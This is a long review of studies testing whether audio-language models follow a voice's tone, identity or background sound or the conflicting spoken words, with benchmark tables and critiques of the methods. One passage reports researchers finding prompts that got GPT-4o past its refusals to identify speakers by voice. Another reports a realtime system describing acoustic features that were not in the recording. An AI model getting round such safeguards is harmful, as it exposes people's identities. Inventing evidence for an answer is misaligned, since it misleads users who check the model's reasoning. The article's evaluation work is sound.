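Most of the scores beat their baselines, so the answers are related to the clips, but it's less clear that they're related to the sound. In one clip a character says "You're right, the party's fantastic" and adds that hearing about it "never gets old". The correct answer is anger, but the model in the published example answered "excitement", which is what the words literally express. More often, models answered "ridicule" or "frustration" on these clips, regardless of which negative emotion was correct. Chen and colleagues take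 this as a sign that models detect the conflict but can't interpret it. They may be right, but most people would spot the sarcasm from the transcript alone, so answering "ridicule" doesn't prove that a model used the tone.

On clips with no words, the models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest and mostly answered "neutral". Text dominance can't explain its errors, because there were no words to follow. Some questions were also odd, such as the published example, which asks what emotion "the literal meaning of this statement" conveys when the clip contains no statement.

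### Telling a model to ignore the words

Corrêa and colleagues make the conflict much clearer by using synthetic clips, with each sentence spoken in four deliveries. Their prompt explicitly told four open models (Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2, Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN) to "Ignore word meaning; do not transcribe."

The instruction didn't get the models to follow the voice. When a sentence named an emotion, the models answered with that emotion 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the synthesiser. They matched the voice 25% to 29% of the time, and a model answering from the words alone would score 25% here. The words generally had less influence when a sentence only hinted at its emotion. Corrêa and colleagues used a single prompt throughout, so they can't tell whether the instruction helped a little.

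The dedicated emotion classifier scored 46% to 53%, about the same whatever the sentence was about. The audio-language models' results on neutral sentences are more revealing because neutral wording doesn't suggest a misleading emotion.

| System | Matched the voice, neutral sentences | Answered "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 37.5–41.3% | 76.9–86.5% |
| DeSTA2 | 29.8–38.4% | 7.6–10.5% |
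| SALMONN | 25.9–36.5% | 71.1–92.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.1–26.9% | 6.7–11.5% |
| Dedicated classifier | 47.1–50.0% | 1.0–9.0% |

Audio Flamingo 3 recognises emotion in the voice better than its accuracy suggests. Across the three synthesisers there are 312 clips of neutral sentences, and the model's percentages correspond to 122 correct answers and 56 answers other than "neutral". Only 78 of the clips have a neutral voice, so at least $122 - 78 = 44$ of those 56 answers (79%) were correct. But the model rarely answered anything other than "neutral" on these clips, and when the words named an emotion it stopped using the voice almost entirely.

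Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, seldom answered "neutral", so the neutral words don't explain its errors. Its other answers were no better than chance.

### More natural conflicts

Corrêa and colleagues' clips can sound arbitrary, since people rarely say they are furious in a cheerful voice. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *When Tone and Words Disagree*, gave each conflict a reason. In their dataset, CASE, a soldier recording a last message says "Mom, Dad I love you" in terror, and a man with a dry sense of humour calmly mentions that the building is on fire. They wrote the lines with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a speech synthesiser to generate them in 21 voices. Twelve people then checked every clip and discarded those whose intended emotion was weak or unclear. That left 378 clips in Chinese and English, covering seven emotions.

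Qwen2.5-Omni got 34.7% of the clips right and Qwen2-Audio got 32.5%. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same clips under the name TWIN-SER and gives the label counts. The most common emotion is sadness, with 82 clips, so always answering "sad" would score 21.7%. Both models did better than that, but far worse than on some other emotion datasets.

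| Dataset | Deliberate conflict? | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | Yes | 32.5% | 34.7% |
| RAVDESS (English, acted) | No | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| EmoDB (German, acted) | No | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| EMOVO (Italian) | No | 26.9% | 27.9% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to conflict, but both models did even worse on Italian recordings with no deliberate conflict (last row), which makes that explanation hard to accept as it stands. CASE also lacks the matched clips needed to directly separate the effect of conflict from that of unfamiliar voices or difficult emotions. The published accuracy figures don't include how many of the wrong answers named the emotion in the words. Huang and colleagues cite models confusing anger with disgust as a sign of reliance on words, but a model could just as well confuse the two because they sound alike.

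The RAVDESS actors say the same few neutral sentences in every emotion, which is why LISTEN uses them in its neutral condition. The scores of 75% and 86% in the RAVDESS row must therefore come from the sound, although Peng and colleagues suggest that the words in this dataset give the emotion away. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 34.0% on LISTEN's neutral sentences. LISTEN mixes RAVDESS with four other acted datasets and uses different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. The models may also have been trained on RAVDESS recordings, since it is a popular dataset. Either way, how well a model names an emotion from tone depends heavily on which recordings are used to test it.

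Huang and colleagues also tested older speech encoders, each with a small emotion classifier on top. Whisper's encoder did best of all the existing systems, at 47.3%, even though it was trained to transcribe words. Three encoders designed to preserve the sound of speech scored between 24.5% and 30.0%. Huang and colleagues' own system, which combines the two kinds of encoder, reached 59.4%. So training an encoder to transcribe doesn't necessarily remove information about tone, which a system can also fail to interpret when the sound is preserved.

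### Sarcasm

Sarcasm naturally sets words against voice, as when a speaker says "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy tone. People can often recognise sarcasm from prosody alone, according to research reviewed in *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The most reliable cue is that sarcastic lines last longer. Pitch is less reliable, because studies disagree about whether it rises or falls, even within English.

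In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which evidence models use by altering 690 lines from English sitcoms and 3,960 from Chinese conversations. One version flattened the pitch and loudness but kept the words, while another kept the melody but made the words hard to understand. For each version, they asked Qwen3-Omni whether the speaker was sarcastic and measured how strongly it leaned towards "yes". The score below is the probability that the model leaned further towards "yes" for a random sarcastic line than for a random sincere one, so 0.5 is chance.

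| Version | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| Mostly words | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Mostly melody | 0.370 | 0.549 |

The 0.370 is below chance because the model tended to answer "no" to long stretches of unintelligible speech, and the sarcastic English lines were longer. After Sun and colleagues corrected for length, the version with the words still scored higher than the version with the melody, by 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Chinese.

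The model reacted to the melody. For 82.5% of the English lines and 74.8% of the Chinese ones, it leaned further towards "yes" than it did for a version without words or melody. But this happened almost as much for sincere lines as for sarcastic ones, and the shift was never large enough to change an answer, so the model said "no" to every clip. Recording only the answers would have missed the shift, which would have looked useful on its own.

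Delivery seems to help more when the words are intelligible. In English, the original speech scored 0.106 higher than the flattened version, and 0.090 higher when Sun and colleagues compared only lines by the same speaker. Some of this gap may come from lost words rather than lost tone, because flattening also made the speech harder to transcribe. In Chinese, the advantage was 0.046 and nearly disappeared within single conversations.

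Chen, Wei and colleagues, a different team from the one behind LISTEN, examined what happened to Qwen3-Omni's errors when they added recordings to the transcripts of English sitcom lines and Chinese stand-up comedy.

| Change after adding the recording, as a share of all clips | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere lines called sarcastic | +9.8 points | +8.6 points |
| Sarcastic lines missed | −7.5 points | −9.7 points |
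| Overall accuracy, from the two rows above | −2.3 points | +1.1 points |

They write that audio adds false alarms "without improving true positive detection", but their own figures show that the model missed fewer sarcastic lines with audio, which means it caught more of them. The recordings mainly made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic". In its false alarms the model followed the voice, since only the delivery of those sincere lines gave it reason to suspect sarcasm.

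The false alarms tended to have higher pitch and more irregular pauses, although real sarcasm in the English recordings was *lower* in pitch. Chen, Wei and colleagues then took sincere lines that the models had judged correctly, raised their pitch by 8.8% and lengthened some of the pauses. The models then labeled 34% to 61% of the English lines and 19% to 41% of the Chinese lines sarcastic, depending on the model and whether the speech was full or muffled. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made this error less often, on 5% to 17% of lines. Pitch and pauses may not explain all of the errors, because every line was judged correctly at the start and any disturbance could only add errors, but the models appear to treat lively speech as sarcastic.

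A system built to detect sarcasm can do reasonably well from recordings. In *ProSarc*, Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained one to compare moment-to-moment prosody with the emotional tone of the whole utterance. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed sarcasm and false alarms, was 75.3 out of 100 on the English sitcom lines. Even this specialised detector had more trouble with spontaneous speech from podcasts, where its score fell to 62.9.

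### Pain

Most of the voices so far came from actors or synthesisers. Li and colleagues tested seven models on recordings of people in actual pain, taken from an existing dataset called TAME-Pain. Volunteers held a hand in water at 0–4 °C, or in warm water as a control, while they read neutral sentences aloud and, separately, rated their pain aloud from 1 to 10. The same people under the same conditions therefore produced some speech in which only the voice could reveal pain and some in which the words stated it.

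Li and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or more as pain. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on the pain clips and on the no-pain clips, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

On the neutral sentences, all seven models scored between 48.1% and 50.2%, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are much newer than the models in LISTEN. On the spoken ratings, the same models scored 89.1% to 99.7%, and 87.5% to 99.5% when they had to sort the pain into three levels. The spoken-rating task is very easy, because the prompt explains which numbers count as pain and the model only has to recognize the number. Still, the high scores show that the models could follow the question and make out the speech.

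Hearing pain in a neutral sentence is hard, and it's unclear how well people would do. A conventional classifier that Li and colleagues trained on 88 acoustic measurements reached 65.7% on new speakers, but it had information about how each speaker usually sounded. When the researchers gave the models a similar advantage, by playing two clips of one person reading the same sentence and asking which was the painful one, scores ranged from 40.9% to 52.4%. OpenAI's gpt-realtime chose the second clip all 208 times. Twenty labelled examples from the same speaker didn't help much either. They raised the share of clips that Gemini 3.5 Flash called painful from under 1% to 66%, but it applied the label equally often to clips with and without pain.

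Most of the models answered "no pain" to nearly every neutral sentence, as one would expect from a model that follows the words. The exceptions were gpt-realtime and its smaller version. When given only the transcripts, gpt-realtime answered "pain" 6.3% of the time, but when given recordings of the same sentences, it answered "pain" for 85.0% of the no-pain clips. Its balanced accuracy of 49.6% implies that it also answered "pain" for about 84% of the pain clips. The recordings made the model far more likely to report pain, whether the speaker had rated their pain low or high.

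## Does the same hold for speaker traits and background sound?

Emotion is an awkward cue to test because people often disagree about what a voice expresses. They hardly ever mistake a young man's voice for an elderly woman's, and most can tell the sound of a kitchen from that of a busy road. If models missed emotion only because it is subtle, they should follow the sound much more reliably on these easier cues. Some models do for some cues, but several that recognise a speaker's gender from the voice more than nine times in ten get it wrong almost every time the speaker claims to be the other gender.

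### Three kinds of conflict

Xiong and colleagues tested the same seven models on all three kinds of conflict in DEAF. Of its 2,756 clips, 1,248 test emotion, 1,260 test background sound, and 248 test the speaker's age and gender (speaker identity). The background clips pair speech about one place with noise from another. The identity clips use four synthetic voices (a young man, a young woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman), each reading lines that suggest a speaker of a different age or gender.

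At the first of the test's three levels, the prompt contains only a question, so only the spoken words can conflict with the sound. Acoustic robustness scores at this level range from 0.9% to 24.8% for emotion and from 1.3% to 24.5% for background sound. For identity, they are between 39.6% and 47.1% for every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, which scored 1.7%. This score falls once accuracy passes 50%, so it doesn't show how well the best models did on identity. Plain accuracy on the conflict clips shows larger differences.

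| Model | Emotion | Background sound | Age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 9.8% | 5.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 14.3% | 71.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 4.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 4.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 2.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The columns aren't equally hard. Guessing between "male" and "female", or between "young" and "old", is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for four emotions and about 6% of the time for 18 places. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 54.7% is therefore only slightly better than chance. The top three models must have used the voice, though, because a model that answered from the words alone would score zero. They still missed more than a quarter of these clips, while the human annotators missed none.

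### Kitchens, laundry rooms and traffic

The 18 places fall into six categories with three places in each, so kitchen, laundry room and living room are all domestic. Xiong and colleagues used the categories to make two grades of conflict. A sentence about a kitchen might come with laundry-room noise, which is from the same category, or with traffic, which is from a different one. Their *environment discrimination index* is the difference in accuracy between the two:

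$$\mathrm{EDI} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{cross}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{within}}$$

The models didn't fail only because domestic rooms sound alike, since they also did badly on distant pairs, such as a busy junction behind talk of a kitchen. All seven were more accurate on these than on close pairs, but by no more than 10 points. Even Qwen3-Omni, the best model, got only about 19% of the distant pairs and 9% of the close ones right. These estimates follow from its overall accuracy of 14.3% and its index (the gap between the two grades) of 10.0, because the grades have equal numbers of clips. A low index doesn't mean a model is accurate, since the index is zero both for a model that is always right and for one that is always wrong. SALMONN's index was 0.1 because it got about 5% right on both grades.

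For some models, following the words doesn't explain all these errors. Xiong and colleagues also played each sentence with a background that matched it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the grader gave the matched clip and the conflict clip the same label in 60.4% of pairs. The model got only 4.3% of the conflict clips right, so it must have failed on both clips in at least 56% of pairs. A model that answered from the words would have passed on the matched clip, where the words name the right place. Gemini 3 Flash may have reported no background, or described it too vaguely for the grader. By the same reasoning, Qwen2-Audio failed on both clips in at least a third of pairs. For the other five models, the two labels differed in 83% to 94% of pairs, which is closer to what following the words would produce.

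The scores are also harder to interpret because they average over noise that ranged from ten times the power of the speech to a tenth of it. People got 75.0% right under the same conditions, so the task was possible but not trivial. Wang, Li and Yoshino's test of which sound came first gives firmer evidence that words can override a background sound. Step-Audio-2-mini did well when it heard only the sounds, but badly when a speaker described them in the reverse order.

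### False claims about one's own voice

The speakers in VoxParadox say false things about themselves, and nearly every model does badly as a result. Pang and colleagues wrote 200 items for each of ten tasks: identifying age, gender, emotion and intonation; counting speakers; recognising a repeated speaker; and comparing pitch, volume, speed and vocal range across three versions of a sentence. On average, twelve models answered correctly 15.33% of the time and agreed with the false claim 64.34% of the time.

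The best model, Audio Flamingo 2, scored 30.85%. Guessing would give about 27.5%, since gender questions have two options and the others four. The model beat that only because it got 99% of the gender questions right. It averaged 23% on the other nine tasks. People who listened to a sample of 200 items got 80.9% right. They did worst on intonation, at 56.2%, and made no mistakes on gender.

The same twelve models do better on the paralinguistic questions in MMSU, a general test of speech understanding that doesn't deliberately set the words against the voice. They averaged 36.5% on those questions. Step-Audio-R1 scored highest with 54.5%, compared with 17.5% on VoxParadox. But MMSU uses different recordings and questions, so conflict may not explain the whole drop.

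Gender allows a closer comparison, because other researchers have tested it with ordinary recordings. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could extract private facts from a voice, using 22,064 clips of real people, most of them public lecturers. When the models were given transcripts instead of audio, their accuracy generally fell below chance, so their success with gender must have come from the sound.

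| Model | MMSU, paralinguistic questions | VoxParadox, all tasks | Gender, ordinary recordings | Gender, VoxParadox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1% | 24.7% | 94.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.1% | 10.6% | 96.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 41.5% | 19.0% | 95.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.4% | 14.9% | 95.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 33.5% | 8.0% | 93.9% | 2.0% |

The third column of figures is from HearSay, which used the Flash version of Qwen3-Omni. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with speakers of Southeast Asian languages. With questions in English, four of these five models scored between 91.9 and 95.8 out of 100 on gender, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 65.0. The synthetic voices in VoxParadox can't explain the collapse, since people identified their gender perfectly. These models can identify a speaker's gender from the voice, but most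 of them fail to when the speaker says a sentence such as "Being female, I feel empowered."

The case is weaker for age. The nine open models in HearSay got only 30.5% of ages right even without a misleading claim, so wrong ages in VoxParadox may partly reflect difficulty judging age from a voice. Models also differ in how much they follow the words. Kimi-Audio got 79% of the emotion items right, while Audio Flamingo 2 got none and five others got 0.5% or less. Step-Audio-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted speakers correctly more than 92% of the time, even when the speakers claimed a different number.

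### What happens when the words disappear

Audio Flamingo 3's gain of 21 points on the reversed clips was typical. GPT-4o Audio rose from 8.6% to 43.9%, Kimi-Audio from 19.0% to 41.2%, Qwen2-Audio from 14.9% to 35.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.7% to 39.9%. Audio Flamingo 2, which had seldom followed the claims, rose only from 30.9% to 33.6%.

So intelligible words do distract these models from evidence they can otherwise use. About 10 of Audio Flamingo 3's 21 extra points only bring it up to the level of guessing, which any model would reach once nothing steered it towards the wrong option. The other 11 suggest that it hears some of the evidence. The false claims therefore make the models' hearing look worse than it is, but it still isn't good on these ten tasks. Even without the words, the best model was right less than half the time, well below what people managed with the misleading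 words present.

### Accent and age in live systems

Most of the models covered so far date from 2024 and 2025, and all of them answered in text. Bartelds and colleagues tested four newer systems that hold spoken conversations: OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni.

In the accent test, five synthetic voices with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read travel passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, so no passage matched its reader's accent. The passages make their topic obvious. The one about Italy uses the word "Italian" ten times in a single sentence. But anyone can read aloud about Italy, so the topic is very poor evidence of where a speaker comes from. The researchers asked each system where the speaker sounded as if they were from, and ran each of the 15 recordings five times.

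Qwen3.5-Omni Plus did best, naming the right accent in 13 of 15 runs for the Indian voice, 10 each for the Australian and French voices, 2 for the Nigerian voice and none for the Mandarin voice. Gemini Live was right in 7 of 15 runs for the Indian voice and at most 2 for any other. GPT-Realtime-2 was right at most once per voice, and Qwen3.5-Omni Flash was never right. These last three models mostly named the country in the passage. Five human listeners, choosing from a list that included that country, picked the correct accent in 19 of 25 judgments.

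The prompt also asked for audible evidence, such as vowel quality or rhythm, and systems offered such evidence even when they named the wrong country. When an Australian voice read the passage about Italy, GPT-Realtime-2 answered that the speaker sounded Italian and described acoustic features that weren't in the recording. So a detailed description of someone's vowels doesn't show that a system based its answer on them. When the answer is wrong, a user who asked for reasons in order to check it would end up more confident in it.

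The age test used four older adult voices reading two monologues written for a small child, one of which begins "Mommy, Mommy, guess what?" The systems were prompted not to infer age from the content and to go by the voice if the two conflicted.

| System | Runs with an adult age, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 2 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 0 |

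In the remaining runs, the systems judged the speaker to be a child, typically about five years old. The human listeners' median age estimates for the four voices ranged from 40 to 85. Even when Gemini Live recognised a voice as mature, its median estimates were between 32.5 and 55.

Doing well on accents didn't predict doing well on age. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus was the best at accents but almost always wrong about age, while Gemini Live was closer to the reverse. This makes it hard to explain the errors by how much each system relies on the voice in general.

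These tests are small, with the 40 runs per system coming from only eight recordings. The voices also never read anything neutral, so the tests don't directly measure how well the systems would have done without misleading words. This gap matters a good deal for accent, because the open models in HearSay identified only 25.9% of real accents correctly, and some of the realtime systems' errors could reflect the same weakness. It matters less for age, because a system that is bad at judging age from a voice might estimate 45 for a 70-year-old speaker, but it wouldn't estimate five.

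### Why does identity hold up in one test and not the other?

Audio Flamingo 3 got 66.4% of DEAF's age and gender clips right, but only 10% of the age items and 16% of the gender items in VoxParadox. Qwen3-Omni got 71.1% right on DEAF, but only 17.5% on age and 4.5% on gender in VoxParadox. Both benchmarks use ElevenLabs voices, so speech quality probably doesn't explain the difference.

Models did better on identity than on emotion in both DEAF and VoxParadox, if one goes by the median VoxParadox model, which got 12.5% of the gender items right, 9.5% of the age items and 1% of the emotion items. (Kimi-Audio's 79% on emotion makes the averages misleading.) The level of the scores differed between the tests, though, and the typical VoxParadox score on both age and gender is far below what guessing would give.

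Several differences in design could be responsible:

- *The answer format.* DEAF has open questions, while VoxParadox lists the speaker's false claim among the options.
- *The question.* DEAF asks for the "perceived" gender and how old the speaker "sounds", which points to the voice. VoxParadox asks "What is the speaker's gender?", which doesn't.
- *The sentences.* Every VoxParadox speaker states the false trait outright. Some of DEAF's sentences only hint at it.
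- *The voices.* DEAF has just two ages, young and elderly, and people told them apart every time. VoxParadox has four age groups, from child to elderly, and people chose the right one only 61.1% of the time.

The last difference helps to explain the results for age but not those for gender, because people got perfect scores on both gender tests. The remaining possible explanations for the gender results are the differences in format, question and sentences.

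The wording of the question probably matters most for gender, because what speakers say about their own gender is some evidence of it. Wording can't fully explain the low scores, though, since Qwen3-Omni also got only 4% of the pitch items right. Using DEAF's open questions with the VoxParadox clips would show how much the answer options and the phrasing contribute.

DEAF's identity result also depends on only four voices, one for each combination of age and gender. If a model does unusually well or badly on one of them, that affects its results on about a quarter of the clips.

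### A model trained not to answer

GPT-4o-Audio's 0.9% on identity is far enough below the other models' scores to need a separate explanation. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model may in effect transcribe the speech and reason from the text. They also considered whether it was refusing to answer, and largely ruled that out for emotion. On the emotion conflict clips, 64.7% of its answers named the emotion in the words, and when a prompt stated the correct emotion, it gave that answer 93.6% of the time. They made no such check for identity, where refusal is much more likely.

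OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes training the model to refuse questions about traits that a recording can't establish, such as gender identity, and to hedge its answers about traits that one could plausibly hear, such as accent. OpenAI also trained it not to identify people by their voices. Age isn't listed in either group of traits, and "perceived gender" isn't quite the same as gender identity, but the training may still affect the model's answers about both.

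*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o refused nearly every request to classify a speaker's age or gender, though it was willing to name emotions. In HearSay it refused 63.4% of the gender questions and answered 4.3% correctly. Most of the remaining third, which were neither refusals nor correct answers, were probably evasive replies, because a model that guessed would have been right about half the time.

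Whether the model refuses depends on how the task is posed. Lin and colleagues gave it two versions of essentially the same task, deciding whether two clips came from the same speaker, and it tended to refuse one and answer the other. In a similar task, Liao and colleagues found that it refused 89.5% of the time and was right whenever it answered. Yet on Liao and colleagues' age questions, it scored 36.9 out of 100, level with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

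The model can tell voices apart. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, found prompts that got past most of the refusals, then asked the model to name 12 public figures from recordings made after its training data ended. They discarded clips whose speaker it could identify from the transcript. The model recognised Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72.1% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time.

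DEAF's figures also fit refusal. GPT-4o-Audio received the same label for the matched and the conflicting clip in 64.2% of identity pairs. Since it was right on only 0.9% of the conflicting clips, it must have failed on both clips in at least 63% of pairs. A model that relied on the words would have got the matched clip right, because there the words and the voice agreed. The most likely reason for the failures is that the model refused or answered too guardedly for the grader to accept, which makes the 0.9% nearly useless as a measure of what the model detects in the audio. The label changed in up to 36% of pairs, so some answers may have followed the words.

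VoxParadox shows more directly that GPT-4o Audio follows the words. Across all 2,000 items, the model chose the true answer 8.6% of the time and the false claim 81.6% of the time, so it refused fewer than 200 items. It got 11 of the 400 items on age and gender right. Even if all the possible refusals were among those 400, it must have accepted the speaker's false claim about their age or gender at least 190 times.

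## Does it matter whether the words state the false cue or only suggest it?

The difference in wording between VoxParadox and DEAF could matter a lot. If models mainly react to particular words, such as "happy" or "female", they should use the voice more when those words are left out. Two teams have analysed the same emotion clips to check this. Without the emotion word, models repeat the misleading emotion less often, some much less. But only one model clearly uses the voice more.

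*Explicit wording* names the misleading attribute, and *implicit wording* only suggests it through context.

| Misleading cue | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" | "I can't stop smiling after our date last night." |
| A kitchen | "I'm cooking dinner in the kitchen" | "The onions are nearly done, so drain the pasta." |
| A woman | "As a mother of three" | "I was in labour for nineteen hours." |

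The emotion sentences come from Corrêa and colleagues. The explicit kitchen and mother sentences are the openings of two items that Xiong and colleagues published with DEAF, and the other two are illustrations. The distinction between explicit and implicit is less clear for speakers, because the sentence about the mother doesn't contain the word "female" and a model still has to make a small inference. Chen and colleagues use the terms differently in LISTEN, where explicit emotion is in the words and implicit emotion is in the delivery.

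A model that matches keywords can pick "happy" out of the puppy sentence, but the sentence about the date has no emotion keyword, so the model should follow the words far less often there. If a model instead infers the emotion from the overall meaning, both sentences should mislead it about equally often.

A small gap is therefore good evidence of inference. A large gap is weaker evidence of keyword matching, because hints can be ambiguous. For example, someone who can't stop smiling might be nervous. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) concludes that text-only language models do more than spot emotion words, but that such words help them decide which emotion a text expresses. Conflict tests require that same decision, so some gap should appear even in a model that understands both kinds of sentence.

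### DEAF's comparison

Xiong and colleagues calculated their acoustic robustness score separately for explicit and implicit items, then subtracted the implicit score from the explicit one. A negative difference means a model scored lower when the words named the misleading attribute. Asterisks mark differences with p below 0.01.

| Model | Emotion | Background sound | Age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
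| Audio Flamingo 3 | −8.9* | −5.0* | −2.5 |
| SALMONN | −2.8* | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 | +0.7 | −3.5* |
| Qwen2-Audio | −1.3 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | +0.8 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.4 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.6* | +0.4 | −1.5 |

Only 5 of the 21 differences pass that threshold. The two largest are for Audio Flamingo 3, which lost 4.8 to 12.8 points on emotion and 1.7 to 8.2 on background sound (95% intervals). Xiong and colleagues conclude that explicitness isn't a main cause of text dominance for most models, and that Audio Flamingo 3 relies heavily on keyword matching.

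Chance would produce about 0.2 such results in 21 comparisons, so some of the five are probably real. The two weakest are SALMONN's (p = 0.003) and Gemini 3 Flash's (p = 0.007), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 21 tests. Gemini 3 Flash's gain is also very small. If its sensitivity score stayed the same, 2.6 points of robustness would be about 1.4 points of accuracy, or roughly 5 of the 351 conflict clips with explicit emotion sentences.

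### Scores with no room to fall

The 16 other differences don't rule out an effect of wording. At the first of DEAF's three levels, GPT-4o-Audio's robustness was below 2% on all three cues, so explicit wording could lower those scores by no more than 2 points, however much it affected the model's answers (a *floor effect*). Seven of the 21 pairs had scores below 10% at that level.

Xiong and colleagues don't state which levels their comparison covers. If it includes the third level, where a misleading prompt supports the misleading words, the problem is worse, because every model scored below 7% on emotion at that level.

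The floor effect can't explain all the small differences, though. Qwen3-Omni scored 24.5% on background sound, so it had as much room to fall as Audio Flamingo 3 had on emotion, but it lost only 0.8 points.

The identity column has a different problem because robustness peaks at about 50% accuracy. A model that got every matched clip right, along with 40% of the explicit conflict clips and 60% of the implicit ones, would score 48% on both. Above the peak, a lower score means higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 54.7% of the identity conflict clips right at the first level, so its 3.5-point loss could mean that explicit wording made it more accurate. Xiong and colleagues take the loss as a sign that explicit references to identity strongly bias the model, but the score isn't enough to establish that. There were also only 104 identity conflict clips to divide between the two kinds of wording.

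A more basic problem is that robustness depends on how often a model matches the voice, while text dominance depends on how often it repeats the words. On the emotion conflict clips, GPT-4o-Audio's answers matched the voice only 0.4% of the time. Its robustness would therefore be close to zero for both explicit and implicit sentences, even if it followed nearly all of the explicit ones and far fewer of the implicit ones.

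### The same sentences, counted another way

DEAF's emotion clips use 104 sentences, of which 39 are explicit, 39 implicit and 26 neutral. Corrêa and colleagues, who released the clips as the *Emotionally Incongruent Synthetic Speech Dataset (EMIS)* (2026), counted how often each model's answer matched the words and how often it matched the voice. These figures are averages over their three speech synthesisers.

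| System | Matched the words: explicit | Implicit | Neutral | Matched the voice: explicit | Implicit | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 96.1% | 90.1% | 8.9% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.4% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 26.7% | 33.1% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.2% | 72.6% | 9.3% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| SALMONN | 83.6% | 25.0% | 84.3% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 29.8% |
| Dedicated classifier | 29.9% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% | 48.7% |

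All four models followed the words less when the emotion word was missing. The drop was 6 points for DeSTA2, 21 for Audio Flamingo 3, 26 for Qwen2-Audio and 59 for SALMONN.

The classifier in the last row uses only sound, yet its answers matched the words on 32.4% of the implicit clips, partly because the words and voice agree in a quarter of them. DeSTA2, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio matched the words so much more often that they must be inferring the emotion from the meaning of the sentence. Keyword matching can therefore explain only part of Audio Flamingo 3's reliance on the words, since the model still followed them on more than three quarters of the implicit clips.

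Of the four models, only SALMONN behaves like a keyword matcher, possibly because it is bad at inferring an emotion from a description. It answered "neutral" for most of the neutral sentences and may have treated many of the implicit ones as neutral too.

The models' voice scores changed much less, and most stayed near the 25% they would get from the words alone. Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 26.7% on explicit sentences to 33.1% on implicit ones. The other three gained 0.7 to 3.6 points. Each score for explicit or implicit sentences comes from 468 clips, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

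Three of these models are also in DEAF, so the two analyses can be compared directly. Each number below is the result for explicit sentences minus the result for implicit ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Robustness score (Xiong and colleagues) | Matched the voice (Corrêa and colleagues) | Matched the words (Corrêa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −8.9 | −6.4 | +20.5 |
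| Qwen2-Audio | −1.3 | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| SALMONN | −2.8 | −0.7 | +58.6 |

The two analyses agree reasonably well about how well models use the voice, even though Xiong and colleagues asked an open question while Corrêa and colleagues offered four answers and told the models to ignore the words. In both, Audio Flamingo 3 loses the most when the wording is explicit. The last column shows the effect that the robustness score missed. Qwen2-Audio is among the models least affected by wording in DEAF, but naming the emotion made it follow the words 26 points more often. The conclusion that explicitness matters little therefore holds only for how well most models use the voice, and they barely use it with either kind of sentence.

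SALMONN's loss of 2.8 points in DEAF may not involve the voice. DEAF's accuracy counts only conflict clips, and when the sentence is emotional, a third of those clips have a neutral voice. A model that switches from "happy" to "neutral" on implicit sentences will get some of them right without using the sound. Corrêa and colleagues' voice figures don't have this problem because they include the matched clips, where the same switch turns correct answers into wrong ones.

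### Claims and hints in other tests

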